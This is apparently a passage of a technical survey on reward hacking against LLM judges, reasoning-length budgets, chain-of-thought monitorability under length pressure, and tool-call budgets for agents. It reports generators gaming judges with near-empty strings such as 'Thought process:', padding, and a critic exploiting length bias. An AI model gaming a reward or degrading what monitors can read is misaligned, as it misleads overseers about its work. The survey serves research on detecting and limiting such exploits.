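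Wang designed the experiment to separate the two explanations. He measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(generator's accuracy), where logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)]. The gap was larger between the 3B judge and the 0.5B generator (2.40) than between the 7B judge and the 1.5B generator (1.49). If the gap determined how quickly a judge reached the 30% threshold, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge, but it reached the threshold 2.6 times sooner. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern.

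The full results are less clear. Over the 12 combinations, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator. The experiment therefore barely tested the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the generator.

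The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute implies. All four judges that Wang paired with both generators had a lower AUC on the larger generator's answers. The 1.5B judge's AUC, for instance, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. A judge's accuracy on the current generator's outputs therefore reflects some of the gap between judge and generator, which makes it more useful to track than a score on a fixed benchmark. It is still an incomplete guide, because a Llama judge and an OLMo-2 judge with similar AUCs (0.84 and 0.83) reached plateaus of 67% and 85% against the same generator.

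### Exploits a few characters long

A judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a correct answer, but it kept rewarding the generator as its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

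Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, "Thought process:" on its own passed as a correct answer 67% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it only 12% of the time, so the advantage of larger judges in Wang's experiment does not extend to every kind of exploit. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can share the weakness. In an audit reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%.

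A cap on output length cannot exclude answers this short. Retraining the judge works better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the test strings, though the larger one still accepted a lone comma 5% of the time on one benchmark. Whether that error rate matters depends on how often the generator produces a lone comma.

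### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues combine those two quantities. They define an exploit's exposure as the expected number of times per training step that the judge rewards it:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses containing the exploit × judge's acceptance rate

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, generating 256 responses per step for 300 steps. The model almost never produced empty or manipulative answers on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any of the 14 patterns studied. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data, at 0.3% to 4% each, and trained it against seven judges.

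An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns, and the first to take hold was always the pattern with the highest exposure before training. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first to take hold in only six of these 12 runs, and the pattern that the generator produced most often was first in only two. The test used known patterns planted at artificial rates, so it is weaker evidence about whether an audit would find an exploit that nobody had thought of.

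The results also suggest that a few chance rewards are rarely enough for an exploit to take hold. In the 12 runs, exploits had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before they took hold, and none took hold with an initial exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In the earlier calculation, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% receives at most 0.064 rewards per step from 64 rollouts, one-thirtieth of 1.92. The ten expected occurrences in that calculation are a reason to look for an exploit, but they would probably not have established it by themselves.

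Larger runs produce many more rewards per step. In the ZGCM-1 configuration, with 3,072 responses per step, the same exploit would be rewarded about three times per step if the judge always accepted it. The threshold of 1.92 does not apply directly to such runs, because each response carries less weight in a larger update and the threshold comes from a single small generator.

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, judges vulnerable to the exploits accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of about 1.9, and about 64% of responses to easy problems, which gives about 0.7. A filter that removes easy prompts to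 save compute may therefore concentrate training on the prompts where successful exploits receive the largest advantages, although Lyu and colleagues did not test such a filter.

### The same drift in prompt optimisation

Repeated selection can exploit a judge without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. In one case, a judge compared the reviewing model's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model added an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model's precision in finding defects did not change.

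This field report uses small test sets and single-run figures, so the size of the jump may not generalise, but the mechanism is clear. Each edit was small and permitted, and the optimiser kept whatever raised the score. Wahi's later system limits the number of edits per iteration, but such edits can still accumulate over many iterations unless another check stops them.

### Limits that act on the run

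The simplest limit on a whole run is a maximum number of updates, but the right number is hard to know in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words, and trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against it. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and in two of eight settings it never appeared. A limit of 300 updates would have come too late for three of the six exploits. A limit of 60 would have ended training before any of them began, but the generator would have missed whatever it might have learned later. The generator tended to exploit biases sooner when they often accompanied good answers, probably because training reinforced both together.

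Instead of relying on a fixed number, developers can use early stopping on trusted labels. They regularly test the generator on held-out prompts with reliable answers and keep the checkpoint from before quality began to fall. The test set has to be large enough to reveal the fall. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a real loss of two or three points could pass unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers can't locate the best stopping point without true labels.

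Scoring held-out prompts with the original judge is a poor substitute. It can show that a generator has memorised its training cases, but the boilerplate in Wahi's example would presumably have raised scores on unseen contracts too.

A ceiling on total KL divergence bounds the run however many updates it contains. If an exploit starts at 0.1% of responses, a ceiling of 1 nat per response keeps its share below about 22%, and a ceiling of 5 nats keeps it below about 80%. The same ceiling also limits beneficial changes. The right ceiling varies between setups. In Wang's experiment, onset came at 5 to 7 nats with the 3B judge and smaller generator, and at 14 to 16 nats with the 7B judge and larger generator. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the more common KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

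Refreshing the judge means retraining it during the run on the generator's recent outputs, with trusted labels for a sample of them. This can remove errors that the generator has begun to exploit, but the generator may then exploit others. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning exploit in two runs and restarted them, another pattern took over, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Kenton and colleagues keep the judge frozen and train a critic alongside the generator to argue against its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward, and it no longer collapsed as training continued. The critic needed its own cap because, in preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A soft cap of up to 150 words, with a penalty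 for each excess word, restored the balance between critic and generator.

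## Limits on reasoning length

A developer can enforce a reasoning budget while the generator produces a candidate, or train the generator to keep to one. The two approaches can give very different accuracy with the same number of tokens.

### Stopping or prolonging the reasoning

Truncation stops generation at a fixed number of tokens. If the generator is still reasoning at that point, the candidate contains no answer. It then gets no credit when graded against an answer key, but a fallible judge may still accept it, as some small judges did in Wang's experiment.

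Budget forcing, introduced with the s1 reasoning model in 2025, makes the generator answer even when its reasoning is cut short. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Tarunokusumo and Cunha, 2025) explains that when the reasoning reaches its limit, the system inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the generator has to answer from what it has worked out so far. The system can also prolong the reasoning by appending the word "Wait" when the generator is about to stop early, which often prompts it to check its work. In one illustration, a model calculates 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) as 10, then corrects this to 8 after the system adds "Wait".

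Ending the reasoning at a cap does not guarantee that the model will finish its answer. Tarunokusumo and Cunha fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 525 long worked solutions, then limited it to 256 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. About 75% of its responses reached the limit, and in some the model kept correcting itself after it was prompted for the final answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unfinished responses and a larger reward for shorter correct ones. Average accuracy rose by 9.2% and responses became 41.8% shorter.

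### Why an abrupt stop costs accuracy

A generator that has not learned to work within a token budget reasons as if it had its usual number of tokens. It may spend the first half of its reasoning comparing approaches and the second half carrying one out, so stopping it halfway removes the part that would have produced the answer.

*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared an abrupt stop with a gentler method. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024.

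| Method | Average reasoning tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 4,446 | 11 (36.7%) |
| Gradual steering | 2,046 | 10 (33.3%) |
| No reasoning | – | 7 (23.3%) |
| Abrupt stop at the limit | 2,015 | 5 (16.7%) |

With about the same amount of reasoning, the model solved twice as many problems when the system steered it towards a conclusion as when the system stopped it abruptly. It solved two fewer problems when stopped abruptly than when it skipped the reasoning, but a difference that small could be chance, and it didn't recur on the other three sets of problems.

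The steering doesn't require changing the generator's weights. A small separate network predicts how much reasoning would follow each possible next token. The system multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the predicted probability that the remaining reasoning will fit within the budget, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the generator would begin another check with probability 60% and move to a conclusion with probability 40%, and the predicted chances of staying within the budget are 20% and 80%. The adjusted probabilities are 27% and 73%. Li and colleagues make this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph of reasoning, which adds 0.6% to the total running time.

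Steering reduces the loss but does not always prevent it. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy was 78.3% with full reasoning, 60.2% with steering and 55.4% with an abrupt stop.

Training can help more when the budget is very tight. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow length instructions and compared it with its starting model under budget forcing. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics. They attribute much of this gap to the fact that budget forcing cuts off reasoning midway, while the trained model had learned to write shorter but complete reasoning.

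### Training to a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the target drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then use GRPO with a reward that depends on both correctness and length. In the exact version, the reward is

correct − α · |n* − n|

where "correct" is 1 or 0, n* is the target and n is the length of the output. With their setting of α = 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 points. A correct answer therefore still earns more than a wrong one of exactly the right length, unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

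GRPO's normalisation magnifies small differences in score, so it can make the length term stronger than α implies. Suppose all four candidates in a group are correct, the target is 1,000 tokens, and their lengths are 990, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,010. Their advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the same as in a group where two answers are right and two are wrong. On easy problems, the update may therefore train the generator mostly to match the target length.

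For users who need a ceiling instead of an exact length, the reward becomes

correct · clip(α · (n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" restricts the value to between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so brevity cannot make up for an error. This is still a soft cap, because a correct answer slightly over the limit earns more than a wrong one within it.

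The average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems and within 20–40% on other subjects. Individual answers may have missed by more, because long and short outputs cancel out in an average. The ceiling version was as accurate as a comparison model trained with a 4,096-token context but no length target, so the generator learned to control its length without losing overall accuracy on these tasks.

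### Tightening the limit during training

ThinkPrune lowers the hard limit, L tokens, in stages during reinforcement learning. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), its reward is 1 if the output contains a correct answer within the first L tokens and 0 otherwise. An output already shorter than L tokens gets no extra reward for brevity.

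Lowering the length limit L gradually preserves the training signal. If a generator normally needs 5,000 tokens and the limit starts at 1,000, nearly every candidate scores zero and most groups provide no signal. With a limit of 4,500, only some candidates finish, so the update favours them.

Other methods penalise length within the reward. DAPO, a reinforcement-learning recipe from 2025, penalises overlong outputs, as do Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, who subtract

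λ · max(0, n − B)

where B is a soft budget, n is the length of the trace (the text of the reasoning) and λ is 0.0001 points per token.

Developers can also filter out overlong candidates by excluding truncated outputs from the update. This avoids penalising sound reasoning that was cut off at the limit, but it also removes the training pressure to finish in time. A generator that often exceeds the limit would learn only from the attempts that ended within it. Penalising overlong outputs instead trains the generator to stop sooner, but may discourage the long reasoning that a hard problem requires.

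Another form of pressure has no fixed budget. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a group length penalty, which developers of the Kimi k1.5 model introduced. It compares each output with the shortest and longest in its group and adds β times

0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

to the reward for a correct answer. If three correct answers have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, the adjustments are +0.5β, 0 and −0.5β. Wrong answers can lose points for length but never gain any for brevity. Because the comparison is relative, the pressure to shorten continues however short the answers become.

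These penalties treat every token alike, although some reasoning is useful and some is repetition. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) classifies passages by their role. Compared with an existing method, it penalises passages that work out constraints 10% less and repeated sentences 10% more. Responses were only 3.1% shorter, and average accuracy was the same under both methods, at about 62.1%. Penalising repetition alone had almost no effect on length. The penalty weights differ only slightly between kinds of passage, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a stronger distinction could achieve.

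### Telling the generator how much is left

A length target in the prompt is less useful if the generator cannot track how much it has written. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts a marker into the reasoning each time the generator has used another eighth of its budget. The generator first learns what the markers mean from worked examples, then trains with GRPO. The budget falls from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and then 2,000, and a last phase mixes all four so that the generator can still use the larger ones.

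Correctness accounts for 70% of the maximum reward, correct formatting for 15% and length for 15%. For a budget B, the length part is

max(0, 1 − γ · ((B − n)/B)²)

where γ is 1 for outputs within the budget and 16 for longer ones. An output 25% over budget therefore earns nothing for length, while one at half the budget still earns 75% of the available length reward. The formula gives a small incentive to use up the budget even when the answer is ready, because a correct answer at half the budget earns slightly less than the same answer padded to full length.

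The table shows results on mathematics problems after successive stages of training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Last budget in training | Accuracy at a 2,000-token budget | Responses finished within 2,000 tokens | Accuracy at a 10,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 79.6% | 47.0% | 84.6% |
| 4,000 | 80.0% | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| 3,000 | 80.0% | 66.4% | 87.2% |
| 2,000 | 83.6% | 86.8% | 85.2% |

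Training with a tighter token limit made the generator much more likely to finish within the limit, with no clear loss in performance when it was later given a higher limit. About 13% of responses still exceeded 2,000 tokens, so the system also needed a hard limit. In these tests, the system ended the reasoning at the hard limit and allowed 50 more tokens for the answer.

On two of three mathematics collections, Wen and colleagues report that BudgetThinker gained an average of 4.2% in accuracy over the original model under the same limits, and 5.7% over ThinkPrune. These gains are smaller than Aggarwal and Welleck's 20 to 25 points, but they are averaged over budgets up to 10,000 tokens, and few responses need cutting at the largest budgets. On AIME 2024, the three models were about equal. At 2,000 tokens, for example, the original model solved 14.8% of problems and BudgetThinker 16.3%. Wen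 and colleagues suggest that such problems need long reasoning, and that using a short budget better cannot replace it.

### What a budget costs in accuracy

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the budget. Their StartLux-Decision models answer structured questions, such as whether a policy requires a request to be approved, and they reason only when their initial confidence is below 90%. The DecisionPivot test uses pairs of cases that differ in one detail, and a model gets credit only if it decides both correctly. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning was always capped at 4,096 tokens. The last three columns come from a separate set of held-out decisions that resemble the training data.

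| Soft budget in training | DecisionPivot pairs correct | Held-out decisions correct | Average tokens | Reasoning finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 74.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% |
| 512 | 52.9% | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% |
| 2,048 | 59.2% | 74.3% | 677 | 99.3% |
| 3,072 | 59.9% | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% |

On DecisionPivot, the 512-token budget roughly halved the original reasoning length of 2,100 tokens, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Training without a length penalty gave the highest accuracy. It also made the reasoning 40% longer, and about a third of the traces reached the hard limit before finishing, compared with about a tenth under the 3,072-token budget.

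The scoring rule shows why the smallest budget was so damaging. If a trace uses all 4,096 tokens and turns a 50–50 guess between two options into certainty about the right one, the decision score rises by about 0.22 points. The penalty for that length is 0.36 points with a budget of 512 and 0.10 with a budget of 3,072. With the smaller budget, a correct long calculation therefore scores lower than an uninformed guess.

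Accuracy on the held-out decisions hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would miss this damage. The damaging budget would even score better on some efficiency measures. One such measure, included in Zhu and Li's (2025) survey of methods for shortening reasoning, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divides the square of accuracy by average length. On the held-out decisions, the 512-token model scores 40% higher on this measure than the 3,072-token model that Zhuang and colleagues released.

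The effect also depended on how much reasoning each problem had taken before the penalty. With a single 2,048-token budget for all prompts, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on DecisionPivot cases where the original reasoning took fewer than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where it took 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. Raising the budget to 3,072 tokens reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, shorter reasoning came with better results. Before reinforcement learning, it failed to finish its reasoning on 54% of DecisionPivot cases. Training with a 2,048-token budget raised the share of correct pairs from 53.3% to 61.1%, compared with 59.9% for a 3,072-token budget. Zhuang and colleagues did not report a run without the length penalty at this size, so part of the gain may come from the rest of the training. Even so, a length penalty seems most useful for a generator that often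 fails to stop.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

The StartLux-Decision results fit the usual assumption that a budget saves tokens but lowers accuracy somewhat. On some tasks, however, accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which researchers call inverse scaling in test-time compute.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt states that the user has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was irrelevant Python code, accuracy dropped to about 80%. The model often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then returned to the distracting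 material.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural tests, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. A decline in accuracy with length in the natural tests does not show that length caused the errors, because a response may be long because the model had become confused. Capping the length of such a response would not necessarily have made it correct.

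DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractions, but a decline this large appeared only in the natural tests. On logic puzzles, most models were also less accurate when their natural responses were longer, yet several improved when the researchers requested more reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task fell in both kinds of test, which is better evidence that a cap would help.

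The pattern also varied between models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning in the controlled test with Python distractions. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some to rely on misleading features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. Newer models have replaced the nine they studied, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

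Better training can remove some of these declines without a tight cap. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, a 2025 paper on models that answer questions about sound, an untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for excessive reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

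In a more recent test on realistic legal work, *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) gave agents source documents and asked for finished legal documents, which an evaluator marked against detailed criteria. The study varied the effort setting, a soft control on how much a model reasons, on ten difficult tasks with 545 criteria in total. GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort, then got worse at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and slightly better still at its maximum.

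Higher effort raised accuracy on average, but at the highest setting a few tasks lost more than half of the accuracy they had at medium effort. Geng and Liu attribute these losses to extra reasoning that reinforced a wrong approach. Ten tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the best setting differed among them, so an operator should test several settings instead of assuming that the highest is best.

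### The judge's preference for long answers

A reasoning budget affects the judge only through the text the judge receives. Many systems give the judge only the final answer. In that case, cutting the reasoning from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 may change the answer's quality, but it does not limit the answer's length. If the budget does not cover the answer as well, the generator could even move some of its working there.

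This matters because judges often favour long answers. This can be reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete, but it also rewards padding. Suppose a judge adds one point for every 100 words, whatever they contain. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Judge score | Score after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 150 | 8 | 9.5 | 8 |
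| Same content, padded | 400 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Detailed | 400 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

If the generator produces only the concise and padded versions, the judge picks the padded one. Training on that choice makes later answers more likely to be padded. A cap of 200 words on the visible answer would prevent this, but it would also exclude the detailed answer, which is the best of the three. The bias would remain below the cap, so a 190-word answer would still beat an equally good 150-word one.

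Length-controlled scoring adjusts the judge's score without limiting how much the generator writes. In the example, subtracting one point per 100 words gives the correct ranking, but this depends on estimating the judge's length bias well. Subtracting two points per 100 words wrongly ranks the concise answer above the detailed one, and subtracting half a point wrongly ranks the padded answer above the concise one.

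Evaluations can make a similar correction. A statistical model estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's choice, then calculates the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, and every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. The longer answer wins 73% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. The experiments on preference pairs use length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are corrected in this way. The correction applies only to the final measurement, so a biased judge can still choose padded answers for the training data.

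A cap works well when extra length adds little, as with the 150-word soft limit on critiques in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

Length penalties can also increase the reward for nearly empty answers that a fallible judge accepts. The methods for shortening reasoning were mostly developed with answer keys, where a very short answer earns the bonus only if it is right. Zhao and colleagues found that a fallible judge may accept "Thought process:" on its own. Under the group length penalty, such a response would earn both the reward for correctness and the largest bonus for brevity. Developers should therefore check whether a learned judge accepts nearly empty answers before adding a length penalty.

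### What a monitor can still detect

Reasoning can improve the answer, and a person or a second model can also read it for signs that the generator is doing something unwanted, such as exploiting the judge. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the reasoning to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. Faithfulness, a separate property, is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Pressure to be brief could harm either if the generator leaves out steps that a reader needs.

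Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on competition mathematics separately with ThinkPrune, the group length penalty and L1's exact length reward. They tested the L1 models at three budgets, which gave 15 combinations.

To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict a trained model's answer to a new question after seeing its answer to a similar one. The predictors tried this with and without the trained model's reasoning on the original question. The score is

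(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened one model's reasoning by about 70%, and its score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of two models by 42% and 29% without lowering their scores, and the group length penalty shortened one model's reasoning by 65% while raising its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

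The losses had more to do with inconsistent answers than with missing explanations. After training, the models more often gave different answers to the same question when asked again, which limits how well anyone can predict their answers. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. On a diabetes prediction task, for instance, one model originally answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range. After L1 training, it did so only 91% of the time, and it answered yes about half the time for patients in the prediabetic range. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but this no longer predicted its answers well.

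Monitorability held up better. The researchers added influences that could change an answer, such as evidence of the user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favour a particular diagnosis. A monitor then tried to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. The trained models acknowledged these influences about as often as the originals, except in some cases of very heavy compression. The loss in those cases depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length, so a model could write more than another and still be much harder to monitor.

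The evidence on this question is limited. The models were small, their training rewards came from an answer key, and a single sentence is often enough to reveal that a hint affected an answer. A plan to exploit a judge might take more reasoning to explain, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could still detect such a plan after length training. Their results still give some reason to prefer moderate compression, and to compare a monitor's performance before and after training instead of relying on a minimum number of tokens.

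Any loss of monitorability may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that encourages models to keep information about the output in their reasoning, without specifying what a monitor will look for. The method improved prediction of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, including for models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand.

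## Limits on tool calls

Researchers usually call a generator an agent when it alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it gives an answer. A tool-call budget sets a separate limit on how many times the agent can call each tool in one attempt.

### What the budget counts

An agent with a budget of 20 searches and 5 page visits cannot exchange unused visits for more searches. A limit on turns differs from a limit on calls because one turn can contain several calls. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search tool that accepts several queries at once and counts each query as one unit of the budget, so a batch of five uses five units but only one turn. A limit on spending accounts for differences in price, so one call to an expensive database may use as much of it as 50 searches. Limiting the number of calls does not restrict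 where they go, so an agent within its budget can still open a file or contact a system that it should not.

Liu and colleagues treat the design of an agent as a constrained optimisation problem. For a question x, let bᵢ be the budget for tool i, and cᵢ(x) the number of calls that the agent actually makes to it. The aim is to

maximise E[correct(x)] subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and every question x

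where correct(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over questions. The constraint applies to each question separately, so the agent cannot save calls on an easy question and use them on a hard one.

They limit calls instead of tokens because calls determine how much outside information the agent can collect, and because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. Tokens still count towards the cost:

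cost(x) = token cost(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) · Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the price of one call to tool i. The token cost follows the model provider's prices, which are lower for text that the model has already processed. Liu and colleagues use a flat price of 0.1 cents for searches and page visits.

At that price, the calls themselves account for little of the total cost. One of their agents made an average of 15.6 calls per question, which cost about 1.6 cents out of 9.9. Most of the rest paid for the model to read and reason about what the tools returned. A tool-call budget therefore saves money mainly by reducing tokens, so a developer who caps calls but lets each one return a very long page may save less than expected.

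### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Liu and colleagues tested their budgets on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The table gives results from 2025 for agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The plain agent had no information about its budget.

| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
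|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The plain agent made little use of a larger budget. It averaged about 14 searches whether the limit was 30 or 100, and it reached a limit of 50 on only 0.8% of questions. It usually stopped because it had found a plausible answer or had no other approaches to try. Its accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets, at nearly twice the cost. The standard error of a single run on this many questions is about 0.9 points, so the gain is fairly uncertain.

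Budget Tracker adds text to the prompt and requires no training. At the start, it divides the budget into ranges and recommends a strategy for each. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at a time and open two or three promising pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should narrow the search to two or three precise queries and one or two pages. Below 30%, it should send one focused query or open one page, and below 10% it should make only essential calls. After every tool response, the tracker adds the number of units used and remaining for each tool.

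With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker was about as accurate as the plain agent with a budget of 100, and it cost 31% less. Compared with the plain agent at the same budget of 10, it scored 2.5 points higher but cost 31% more, partly because it opened more pages. Liu and colleagues argue that the agent gains by reading more pages in full, since search results show only short extracts. Their comparison does not separate the effect of the running count from that of the advice to send varied queries first and precise ones later, so the advice alone might also have improved the agent.

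The benefit was much larger in a later test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, where Gemini-3-Flash-Preview used a command line. With a limit of 50 calls, the plain agent resolved 36.8% of the tasks and the agent with the tracker resolved 55.4%, although both used about 46 calls on average. With a limit of 70, they resolved 63.0% and 70.0%.

This pattern probably has the same cause as the loss from stopping reasoning abruptly. When the plain agent could make 70 calls, it averaged 53.6, so a limit of 50 must have interrupted many repairs. An agent that sees the limit approaching can finish a simpler repair in time. On BrowseComp the limit rarely interrupted the agent, except at the smallest budget, so there was less of this damage to prevent. A developer can see how often a cap would take effect by first recording how many calls the agent makes without one.

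### Spending the whole budget

Liu and colleagues also developed BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), which combines the tracker with planning, checking and repeated attempts. The agent first sorts the clues in the question, using broad ones, such as a person's profession, to find possible answers and narrow ones to check them. It then keeps a checklist with branches for alternative leads. The checklist records which steps failed and how many calls each took, so the agent does not repeat an unsuccessful search.

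When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each clue in a separate prompt and marks the clue as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. If the answer satisfies every clue, it joins a set of verified answers. If a few clues remain unverifiable but the lead looks promising and enough budget remains, the agent keeps pursuing it. If the evidence contradicts a clue, or too little budget remains, the agent abandons the lead. A short summary then replaces the old reasoning, and a new attempt begins with the remaining budget.

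The agent also begins a new attempt after finding a verified answer, and continues until it has used up the budget for one of its tools. A language model then compares the verified answers and their evidence, and selects one. If there are no verified answers, the system returns the agent's last proposed answer.

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. It also made about 101 calls per question and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times the plain agent's cost. For a fairer comparison, the plain agent can be run repeatedly, with a majority vote on its answers, until it has used as many calls as BATS. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS was more accurate than this baseline at every budget tested.

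Stopping at the first verified answer gave 18.7% accuracy, so the later attempts and the final choice added 5.9 points. In this shorter version, removing the planning step reduced accuracy to 17.0%, and removing the check reduced it to 15.4%. Removing both reduced it to 14.6%, the same as with Budget Tracker alone at a budget of 100.

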